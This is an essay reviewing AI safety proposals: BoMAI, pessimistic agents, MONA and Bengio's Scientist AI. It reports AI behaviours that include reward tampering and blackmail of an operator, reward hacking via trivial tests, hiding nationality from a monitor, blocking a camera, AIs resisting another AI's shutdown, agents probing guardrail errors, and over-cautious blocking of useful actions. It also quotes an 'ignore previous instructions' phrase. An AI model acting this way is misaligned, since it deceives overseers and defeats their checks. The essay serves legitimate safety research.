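### When the agent mistakes what its reward is

Cohen and colleagues found a flaw in the argument that outside power is useless to the agent. The operator has given every reward for the episode by the time the door opens, but the computer stores those rewards in memory, which somebody could change later.

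The agent could adopt a world model in which the reward is whatever the operator typed, or one in which it is whatever the computer's memory ends up holding. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit all of the agent's experience equally well. An agent that adopted the second might try to trick the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that would change the stored numbers to 1s. It would then care about the outside world again, even though the room had worked perfectly.

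Data can't settle the question, so Cohen and colleagues settle it in the prior. They describe each world model as a program with two working memories. One has a fixed length of ℓ cells, and it is the only one the program can use for computation during an episode. The other is unlimited, but the program can use it only between episodes. A model's prior weight shrinks with the length of the first:

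$$w(\nu) \propto \beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

The memory-based model has to output each reward during the episode, so it must compute in advance what the operator will do in the outside world after the episode ends, which should take extra cells. The operator-based model can leave the outside world frozen until the episode is over. If the first model needs 10 more cells than the second and β is 0.1, it starts with one ten-billionth of the second's weight. That ratio never changes, because the two models make the same predictions about everything the agent observes.

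Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the reward in it doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during the episode than a perfectly accurate model does. They can then prove eventual benignity:

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0} P\big(\text{from some episode on, } \hat\nu \text{ is always benign}\big) = 1$$

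The proof shows that, with a strong enough penalty, the agent's chosen model will almost certainly end up both accurate and no larger than the true one. By the assumption, any such model is benign, so the chosen model will almost certainly end up benign.

Everything therefore depends on the assumption, and Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. They took the ten environments where a neural network had scored above the median. For each, they recorded how many numbers describe the environment's state and, as a rough measure of memory, the width of the smallest network that had scored above the median.

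| Numbers describing the state | Width of the smallest good network |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 |
| 8 | 64 and 128 |
| 11 | 64 and 110 |
| 24 | 400 and 1,600 |

Larger environments tend to need wider networks, but two environments of the same size need widths that differ by a factor of four. The table also compares unrelated games, while the assumption is about a room compared with the same room plus the world around it. Cohen and colleagues say they don't claim to settle the matter and mainly wanted to show that people can test the assumption, which is about as much as the table supports.

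### Where the design is weak

The safety result holds in the limit, but it doesn't specify which value of β is small enough or how many episodes must pass before the agent becomes safe, so the builders could never be sure that the dangerous period was over. Cohen and colleagues reply informally that the agent will learn very early that an open door means no more reward, especially if mentors demonstrate it, and long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, though they call it "hand-waving".

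Strengthening the memory penalty to make the agent eventually safe might also make builders wait much longer for that safety. Lowering β strengthens the penalty, but it can also shrink the prior weight of the true world enormously if the true model needs many cells. As that weight shrinks, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's upper bound on how much the agent needs its mentor grows.

To satisfy the prior support assumption, BoMAI has to simulate the whole world alongside a vast number of alternatives, which takes more computing than anyone has. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, an exhaustive game-playing method that preceded practical programs such as AlphaZero. The historical comparison is fair, but a practical version of BoMAI would have to drop nearly all of the hypotheses, probably including the true one, and the theorems would then no longer apply.

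The reward can also go wrong inside the room, because BoMAI earns it by convincing the operator, and a correct answer helps only as far as the operator can recognise one. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the fault and try again. In the next episode, for example, they could ask for the best argument against the last proposal and become better judges. This works for a flawed proof, but less well for a drug that looks excellent in the room and harms people ten years after they take it. BoMAI would have had no incentive to cause that harm or to avoid it, and unlike a low-bandwidth oracle, it can give the operator pages of text.

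Cohen and colleagues worry more about blackmail. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside the box unless it gets a high reward, and it would have no reason to call the threat off. They answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. But the agent is useless to an operator who never acts on what it tells him, and an operator who does act may not know which part of its advice would carry out the threat.

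Finally, the operator has to give the reward before anyone can try the answer. If BoMAI designs a five-year clinical trial, its reward depends on how promising the design looks at the time. People can tell it the results in a later episode, but they can't change the reward it got for the design. Long projects are possible only if a person can judge each stage when it is completed.

### The 2021 version

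In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter kept the design and main theorems of the first paper. They fully specified the prior, which the first paper had left partly unspecified, and proved that it contains a finite amount of uncertainty, which the result about the mentor requires. They also added two variants meant to give true answers instead of convincing ones.

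In the first, two agents in the same room argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and the operator picks the winner. Researchers had already proposed such debates, hoping that a clever opponent would expose bad arguments. In those proposals, either debater might seize power in the outside world to rig the result. The room discourages this because both agents lose if the door opens early.

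The second variant receives no reward from the operator. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and types the probability *c* that it will happen. The agent's score is log *c* if the event happens and log(1 − *c*) if it doesn't, and the agent tries to maximize its expected score. Suppose the agent thinks an event is 90% likely. Its expected score (in natural logarithms) is −0.69 if the operator types 50%, −0.33 if he types 90%, and −0.47 if he types 99%, so the agent does best by making the operator exactly as confident as it is.

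The agent learns from a log which events happened. It predicts the log's contents as though its own actions couldn't affect them, so it sees no way to rig the outcomes. Cohen and colleagues say this variant still needs the box, because outside it the agent would have a reason to replace the operator with somebody better at forecasting.

### Later agents that rely on caution

Cohen and Hutter later designed agents that don't need a sealed room. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the agent keeps a set of plausible world models and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. Suppose an agent running a dam has three models, under which opening the sluice is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and leaving it shut is worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. Opening it has the higher average, but the agent leaves it shut because the worst case is then 0.5 instead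 of 0.1.

A pessimist would rarely explore, so this agent also defers to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor while deferring less and less. They also prove that, given an assumption about its models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even one its designers couldn't have described in advance.

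*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which they wrote with Neel Nanda, describes an agent that imitates a human demonstrator instead of seeking reward. The agent deliberately underestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take each action, and uses the leftover probability to ask for help. If its plausible models of the demonstrator give action A a probability of 0.5 to 0.7 and action B a probability of 0.3 to 0.5, it does A with probability 0.5, does B with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2. Events that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator acting stay unlikely with the imitator acting. The drawback is that an imitator doesn't aim to do better than the person it copies.

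Like BoMAI, both agents need the truth to be among their hypotheses, and both are far too expensive to run in their ideal form.

### MONA, a practical test of short-sightedness

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried short-sightedness without the room. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a way of training that they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a system to maximize the reward for its present step and all later ones. MONA counts only the present step, but adds an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later:

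$$\text{ordinary: } \max \sum_{t=i}^{T} r_t \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \max\;\big(r_i + \text{approval}_i\big)$$

This partly addresses BoMAI's trouble with long projects. The system can learn to take steps that bring benefits much later, provided the overseer can see beforehand why they should. It gains nothing from a multi-step scheme that only it understands.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. The MONA version had a lower score on the measured reward but did better on hidden tests of good quality. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that training had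 something to improve.)

In another experiment, a model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor checked the rewriting, and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to convey the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, and the same finances with suspicion when the applicant was English. The monitor almost never flagged this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and switching the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

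The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the final rates for the first two rows below from DeepMind's released data. He also ran his own tests, replacing the perfect overseer with a trained classifier.

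| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that a short horizon removes this kind of cheating. The third is much harder to interpret because Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, and ran most of his configurations only once. He also points out that an agent that usually fails at everything has little opportunity to cheat.

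Farquhar and colleagues also found a way to make their own method fail. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job. The model soon learned to get nationality past the monitor again, because the approval it received now depended on what actually happened. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks wise without seeing how it turned out, which is uncomfortable because people usually learn to judge by seeing results.

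MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers. It removes the reward for cheating over several steps, but a model may still do so because of habits from earlier training. BoMAI, by contrast, maximizes the reward for its current episode by definition.

MONA can also keep a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so a MONA system would probably never have learned it. For this reason Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose cheating people could still mostly catch, and proposed it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

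## Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to train a system, Scientist AI, that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Nothing in its training should depend on what people do with the estimate, so it would get no reward for anything its answers bring about, however soon. BoMAI and MONA, by contrast, shorten a system's horizon so that it gains nothing from long schemes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) proposed the design, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) followed with a formal safety case. Michael Cohen, one of BoMAI's inventors, co-wrote both papers.

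Bengio thinks today's models pick up unwanted goals from both stages of their training. Pretraining teaches them to imitate people, who want to survive and to protect their friends. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for getting results. In an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, he pointed to experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to save other AIs from shutdown. He found this hard to explain as a way of earning reward, but a person might do the same.

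Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build the Scientist AI. LawZero's overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), splits agency into three parts: the actions open to a system (a bathroom scale can only display a weight), its preferences about how things turn out (a chess program prefers winning to losing), and its intelligence. The Scientist AI is meant to be very intelligent, with few actions open to it and no preferences. LeCun objects to AI without goals, but the Scientist AI does have a training objective, which is to explain its data. This objective doesn't require a preference about the future, because the data already exist.

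Bengio and colleagues suggested that Scientist AI could help scientists, act as a guardrail that checks what other AI agents propose to do, and help researchers build more intelligent systems safely.

### Separating claims from facts

A model trained to continue internet text learns to write what a person might write, whether or not it is true. LawZero's remedy, called contextualisation, is to turn a sentence from a website into a record that a particular source made a claim on a particular date. That record is true even if the claim is false. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025. The data present a statement as plain fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven result.

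This matters most when many people repeat the same mistake. Suppose a newspaper reports that a town's water is contaminated, and 200 websites repeat the story. An ordinary text predictor sees 201 examples of the claim. The Scientist AI has to find the best explanation of the 201 records. With invented numbers, say there was a 1% chance of contamination beforehand, and the newspaper had a 90% chance of running the story if the water was contaminated and a 5% chance if it wasn't. Then

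$$P(\text{contaminated} \mid \text{story}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 15\%$$

If the websites simply copied the newspaper, they add no evidence and the figure stays at 15%.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, objected that current models already mostly reject conspiracy theories, however often people repeat them. Bengio agreed, but said the models still reproduce biases that most people share.

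The same labels may offer some protection against hidden instructions. If a document contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the system records that somebody wrote them and has no reason to obey.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

The core of the system is the Predictor, *Q*. It takes a statement *y* and some context *x*, and returns a probability. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior

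$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where *Dₙ* is the contextualised data and *P*₀ is a prior, which might favour causal models of the world with short descriptions. The training loss *J* measures how far *Q* is from this target and is zero only when they match. More computing power should therefore bring the Predictor closer to honest probabilities. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

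Most statements that people care about never appear in the data as facts. For example, nobody has a verified list of other people's intentions. A second model, the Explainer, therefore proposes hidden statements that might account for a record. If a record shows somebody claiming X, the Explainer must propose "X is true" as one of these statements. For the newspaper story, it would propose that the water is contaminated, and perhaps also that the newspaper relied on a faulty test. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities to explain the records better. This teaches the Predictor to estimate whether statements are true, even in areas where the data contain only claims. Users can then ask it whether X is true, instead of asking what somebody would say about X.

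The Explainer also helps with hard questions by proposing several sets of hidden statements. The system can then average the Predictor's answers given each set, and people can read the statements as an explanation. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the neutral Predictor judges whatever it proposes.

All of this requires the hidden statements to mean what people think they mean. In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) named this when asked which part of the plan might prove hardest. He had arguments that the meanings shouldn't drift but couldn't completely rule it out. In the water example, "contaminated" might come to mean "what official tests call contaminated", because the two nearly always coincide. Hibbard's agent faced the same difficulty in telling the air from the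 sensor. Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning would fit badly with paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictory claims elsewhere in the data, so the correct one should explain more of the data more simply. This argument is good against large errors but weaker against an error that shows up only in rare cases.

### The scaffold and its guardrail

The Predictor doesn't release its own answers. That is the job of the scaffold, ordinary code that developers write and others can audit. Before it releases an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm *H* would be if it released the answer, and how likely if it kept quiet. It compares the two on a scale of log-odds:

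$$\Delta = \text{logit}\,Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \text{logit}\,Q(H \mid \text{withhold}), \qquad \text{logit}\,p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer. Suppose *H* is the event that somebody poisons the town's water, and a user asks which pumping station has no cameras. The Predictor estimates the chance of *H* at 1 in 1,000 if the scaffold withholds the answer and 3 in 1,000 if it releases it. Δ is then about 1.1. If α is 0.7, which corresponds to a doubling of the odds, the scaffold withholds the answer.

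This rule treats silence as the safe option, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that settings where silence is risky need a separate analysis. The rule also applies to each answer separately. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05, all would pass, but together they could raise the log-odds by 5, multiplying the odds of harm by about 148. The safety case must therefore also assume that a guardrail using the ideal posterior would keep the total risk of a deployment within an acceptable limit.

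A released answer, like an oracle's forecast, can also change the event it predicts. The scaffold handles this by querying what would happen if it released a particular answer. If several answers would each come true, it selects one using written rules that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues note that answering these what-if queries accurately remains an open problem.

### Training that ignores consequences

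Bengio and colleagues call training consequence-invariant if it never rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the effects its released answers would have. This condition applies to the objective, each update, and the choice of which saved version to keep.

| Practice | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | No | It rewards answers for their effect on the people rating them |
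| Reinforcement learning by acting in an environment | No | It rewards the results of the model's own outputs |
| Rewarding forecasts that come true after release | No | The model could gain by making the world easier to predict |
| Planning ahead to improve future accuracy | No | An imagined consequence is still a consequence |
| Keeping the version whose released forecasts did best | No | This selects for influence as well as for accuracy |
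| Training on recordings of what other agents did and what followed | Yes | The events have already happened |
| Training it to predict the effects of its own answers | Yes | The loss depends on accuracy, not on whether the effects are good |

Developers may add what they observe after release to the data for a later training run. But a company that abandoned designs whose forecasts had turned out badly would be selecting on consequences again, even if each training run followed the rules. I think this would be hard to avoid in a business that depends on its track record.

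In mathematical terms, a Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior unchanged, so it can't favour one future over another that the prior treats as equivalent.

In one of the paper's examples, a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and announcing a probability for its next step affects which way it goes. If the announced chance of a step right is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the actual chance. If left and right are mirror images, a Predictor that announces a 60% chance of a step right at position 3 must announce 40% at position −3. This rule prevents it from steering the counter towards position 5, which would require announcing more than 50% at both positions. But it could still steer the counter towards 0 by announcing 40% at position 3 and 60% at −3, because 0 is its own mirror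 image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the situation has.

The requirement applies to the training process, because a half-trained Predictor will almost certainly violate it. Bengio and colleagues concede that the requirement is strong and hard to verify from the system's behaviour. They also leave open exactly how the mathematical definition relates to the informal rule.

### A bound on dangerous Predictors

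Even if the target is honest, training might stop at a dangerous Predictor on the way there. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H*, over a whole deployment, by more than a limit that the designers choose. They sort all possible Predictors into bands that have about the same training loss, and prove that at every step of training

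$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

- ***R*_shell** is a measure of rarity before training. Among the Predictors that random initialisation could produce, some share of each loss band is dangerous, and *R*_shell is the largest of these shares.
- ***C*_bad** is a limit on how much training makes things worse. It is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share of any band.

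If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous share of every band after training is at most the product of the two numbers, *C*_bad × *R*_shell, so the average over all bands can't be higher. The substantive argument is about why the two numbers should be small.

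*R*_shell should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In his talk, Bengio compared this to Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs 100 such moves, the probability that random play wins is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If each error had a 1% chance, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

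*C*_bad should be small because training contains no signal about consequences. Training pushes Predictors towards accuracy and could only push towards dangerous ones by accident.

### When one flaw causes many errors

A smaller, illustrative case shows how much *R*_shell depends on the errors being independent. Suppose harm requires 30 underestimates of risk, each with a probability of 0.1. If they are independent, *R*_shell is 0.1³⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. But if they share a cause, such as the Predictor having wrongly learned that a chemical involved in all 30 questions is harmless, *R*_shell may be 0.1.

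*C*_bad can't be less than 1 here, because its definition includes the first step, before training has changed anything. With a shared cause, the bound is therefore at least 10%, which is too high to accept for a catastrophe. The true probability might be much lower, but the theorem wouldn't prove it.

If errors are independent, the bound depends on *C*_bad. If training made dangerous Predictors 10²⁴ times more common in some band, the bound would rise from 10⁻³⁰ to one in a million. A factor this large is conceivable because training routinely finds networks that random initialisation would almost never produce. The loss bands are meant to allow for that by comparing only Predictors that are about equally accurate. Whether training favours dangerous Predictors within a band is an empirical question about how neural networks learn.

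I doubt the errors would be close to independent. A neural network uses the same weights for every question, so it tends to get related questions wrong together. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence and that the chatbot figure only gives a sense of scale. They give a more detailed bound in an appendix, but warn that its protection can collapse if the harmful errors hardly affect the loss. Thirty wrong answers among a billion would hardly affect an average. As a partial remedy, they require safety questions to make up a minimum share of training. This helps if the training questions resemble the ones on which safety later depends.

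They also offer a simpler argument that doesn't need *C*_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and if a guardrail based on the posterior is safe, the system becomes safe too. A mistaken belief about a chemical, for example, would cause wrong predictions elsewhere, and training would correct the belief. This argument seems more convincing to me, although it applies only once the Predictor is close to the posterior and doesn't establish when that will happen.

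Nobody can calculate *R*_shell or *C*_bad for a real system. Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers search narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Such a search could refute the claim that they are rare by finding many, but it could not confirm the claim even if it found none.

### Bounding harm when the true theory is unknown

The bound on dangerous Predictors uses the posterior as its standard of safety. The posterior averages over theories, so it can make an action look acceptable even when one plausible theory predicts disaster. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a 2024 paper by Bengio, Cohen and others, instead looks for a limit on the harm predicted by the true theory, without knowing which theory that is.

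In the simplest version, the guardrail picks the theory τ with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm:

$$\hat\tau = \arg\max_\tau\; P(\tau \mid D)\,P(H \mid \text{action}, \tau)$$

It then uses that theory's estimate of harm. With enough independent observations, the true theory τ* ends up with the most weight. The chosen theory has at least as large a product as τ* but no more weight, so its estimate of harm must be at least as high:

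$$P(H \mid \text{action}, \tau^*) \;\le\; P(H \mid \text{action}, \hat\tau)$$

Suppose an AI agent that runs the town's waterworks wants to flush a pipe with a new cleaning chemical. Three theories have weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the chance of harm under them is 1%, 5% and 60%. The weighted average is 7.7%, so a guardrail that used this average with a limit of 10% would allow the action. The cautious guardrail uses the chance of harm from the theory with the largest product of weight and harm. The products are 0.007, 0.01 and 0.06, so it uses the third theory's 60% and blocks the action. If the first theory is true, the town has lost a useful procedure that carried a risk of only 1%. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent similarly gives up useful actions for safety.

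The guarantee holds only if the prior gives some probability to a correct theory. If every theory on the list leaves out a reaction between the cleaning agent and the pipe, the predicted chance of harm might be near zero under all of them when it is really 50%. The 2026 safety case also requires a correct model to be among the hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues defend this requirement by allowing any causal model expressible in ordinary language, mathematics or code, which covers every known scientific theory. This is a far weaker assumption than trusting a short list to include a correct theory. In practice, though, the system can weigh only a few explanations for each question, and the true one may not be among them.

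### What the safety case leaves out

Bengio and colleagues describe contextualisation only as a set of requirements. They don't give an algorithm for converting the internet into correctly labelled records, and they accept that an attack on the labelling system itself could succeed.

They also only partly solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it has worked out internally. The network might still contain beliefs that it never expresses in words. Bengio argues that with enough data and computing power, the Predictor might fail to reveal something it could deduce, but would not confidently assert a falsehood. A guardrail can therefore block anything the Predictor can't confidently call safe. Since future harm is rarely certain either way, the guardrail can check whether the posterior probability of harm lies in a certain range, which is a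 question with a definite answer.

Designers have to specify the harm *H*, and the safety case doesn't cover how to do this. They can use ordinary language, which is easier than writing the formal specifications that Guaranteed Safe AI requires. If the wording is ambiguous, the Predictor is supposed to account for every plausible reading, and the guardrail should become more cautious. The guardrail doesn't protect against harms that nobody thought to specify.

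The case also does not cover deliberate misuse, questions designed to trick the system, mistakes caused by too little data, or interactions between several Predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The most important omission may be agents built on top of the Predictor, because LawZero is already working on them.

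### Turning the Predictor into an agent

Users could turn the Predictor into an agent as easily as they could turn one of Karnofsky's tools into one. Wiblin told Bengio that critics saw this as a flaw in the plan. A user might do this unintentionally, because an honest answer about how to cure cancer could be a plan whose third step is to build a powerful agent.

Bengio now plans to convert the system into an agent. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said he had once put too much emphasis on the system not being an agent, even though the world is demanding agents. He wants to build an agent that uses the Predictor to assess whether an action would achieve the user's goal and whether it would cause harm.

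Such an agent may end up searching for its guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, it will stop nearly all the harmful plans that come up by chance. But an agent that considers a million harmful plans will find about 100 that pass, and if harmful plans work better, it will tend to choose one of them. Bengio said a fully adversarial agent is a hopeless case, because no guardrail is perfect. His answer is to train the agent and the guardrail together as one network, which also estimates how reliable its own answers are, and to keep the agent from optimising where the guardrail's answers are uncertain. This should help with mistakes that the guardrail can flag as doubtful, but not with those it makes confidently. The July 2026 theorem doesn't cover this kind of agent.

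### Learning without experimenting

Some critics doubt that a system which never acts can understand the world. Observation alone often can't show what causes what. If patients who take a drug recover more often, the drug may work, or doctors may prefer to give it to healthier patients. A scientist can settle the question by assigning the drug at random.

The Scientist AI would learn from more than correlations. It can use records of other people's experiments, and Bengio and colleagues allow only causal models in which causes come before their effects. In the interview, Bengio added that a good predictor can calculate how much it should expect to learn from an experiment, so the scaffold could recommend experiments and check them for harm. These replies show that the system could do science, but not that it would keep up with an agent that constantly runs its own experiments. Bengio expects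 it to be at least as capable as current models because it reasons in explicit steps about causes, but he has not yet shown this.

Wiblin also asked whether a system that learns what facts look like from mathematics, programs and scientific data could apply this to politics or psychology. He could imagine it working well or failing. Bengio replied that if it failed, it would be unsure and answer with probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would be a safe way to fail. But neural networks are often confident about inputs unlike their training data, and the paper's result about avoiding overconfidence assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people actually ask.

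### Experiments, cost and competition

LawZero has so far published much more theory than evidence. In the interview, Bengio described two kinds of planned experiment. In one, researchers would train small models of under 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, they would fine-tune a larger existing model on contextualised data and measure whether it becomes more honest as training continues and whether it loses ability. Fine-tuning costs much less, but the mathematical guarantees don't apply to it because they assume that training starts from a random network.

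Bengio said that most of the open-weight models LawZero tried in its early work did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects that their developers had trained them too closely to the tests. These drops will make it hard to tell whether his method reduces a model's real abilities.

LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. While a model processed one sentence, the researchers blanked out some of its internal signals or added noise to them, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers also blank out signals during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might detect that it is being trained. If it can, a fine-tuned model might be honest during training and less honest later, so LawZero's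 own fine-tuning experiments would need to test for that.

Bengio argues that a Scientist AI changes only the data format and the training objective, so developers could keep their present networks and most of their methods. He doesn't expect it to cost much more to train than an ordinary model of the same size. Wiblin estimated, and Bengio accepted, that using one as a guardrail for an equally capable agent would roughly double the computing bill. A full-scale version trained from scratch would cost billions of dollars. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, which Bengio thought was enough for a proof of concept, and was negotiating with governments for more.

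Wiblin asked why AI companies hadn't adopted the method if it might produce more capable models. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that the companies are competing too fiercely to spare attention for a different approach. He expects most of them to switch if he can show that the method would make their models safer without making them less capable. Wiblin also gave the case for patching present systems instead. If patches cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they achieve four times as much as a perfect method that removes the last 10%. Bengio replied that people should do both, since he considers even a 1% risk unacceptable.

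Bengio doesn't think the technology would be enough, because somebody could remove the guardrail or use an honest system to seize power. He now considers a dictatorship supported by AI more likely than an accidental loss of control. He would like a coalition of governments to develop advanced AI together, under a treaty that requires members to use safe methods and share the benefits, and forbids them to use AI to dominate others.
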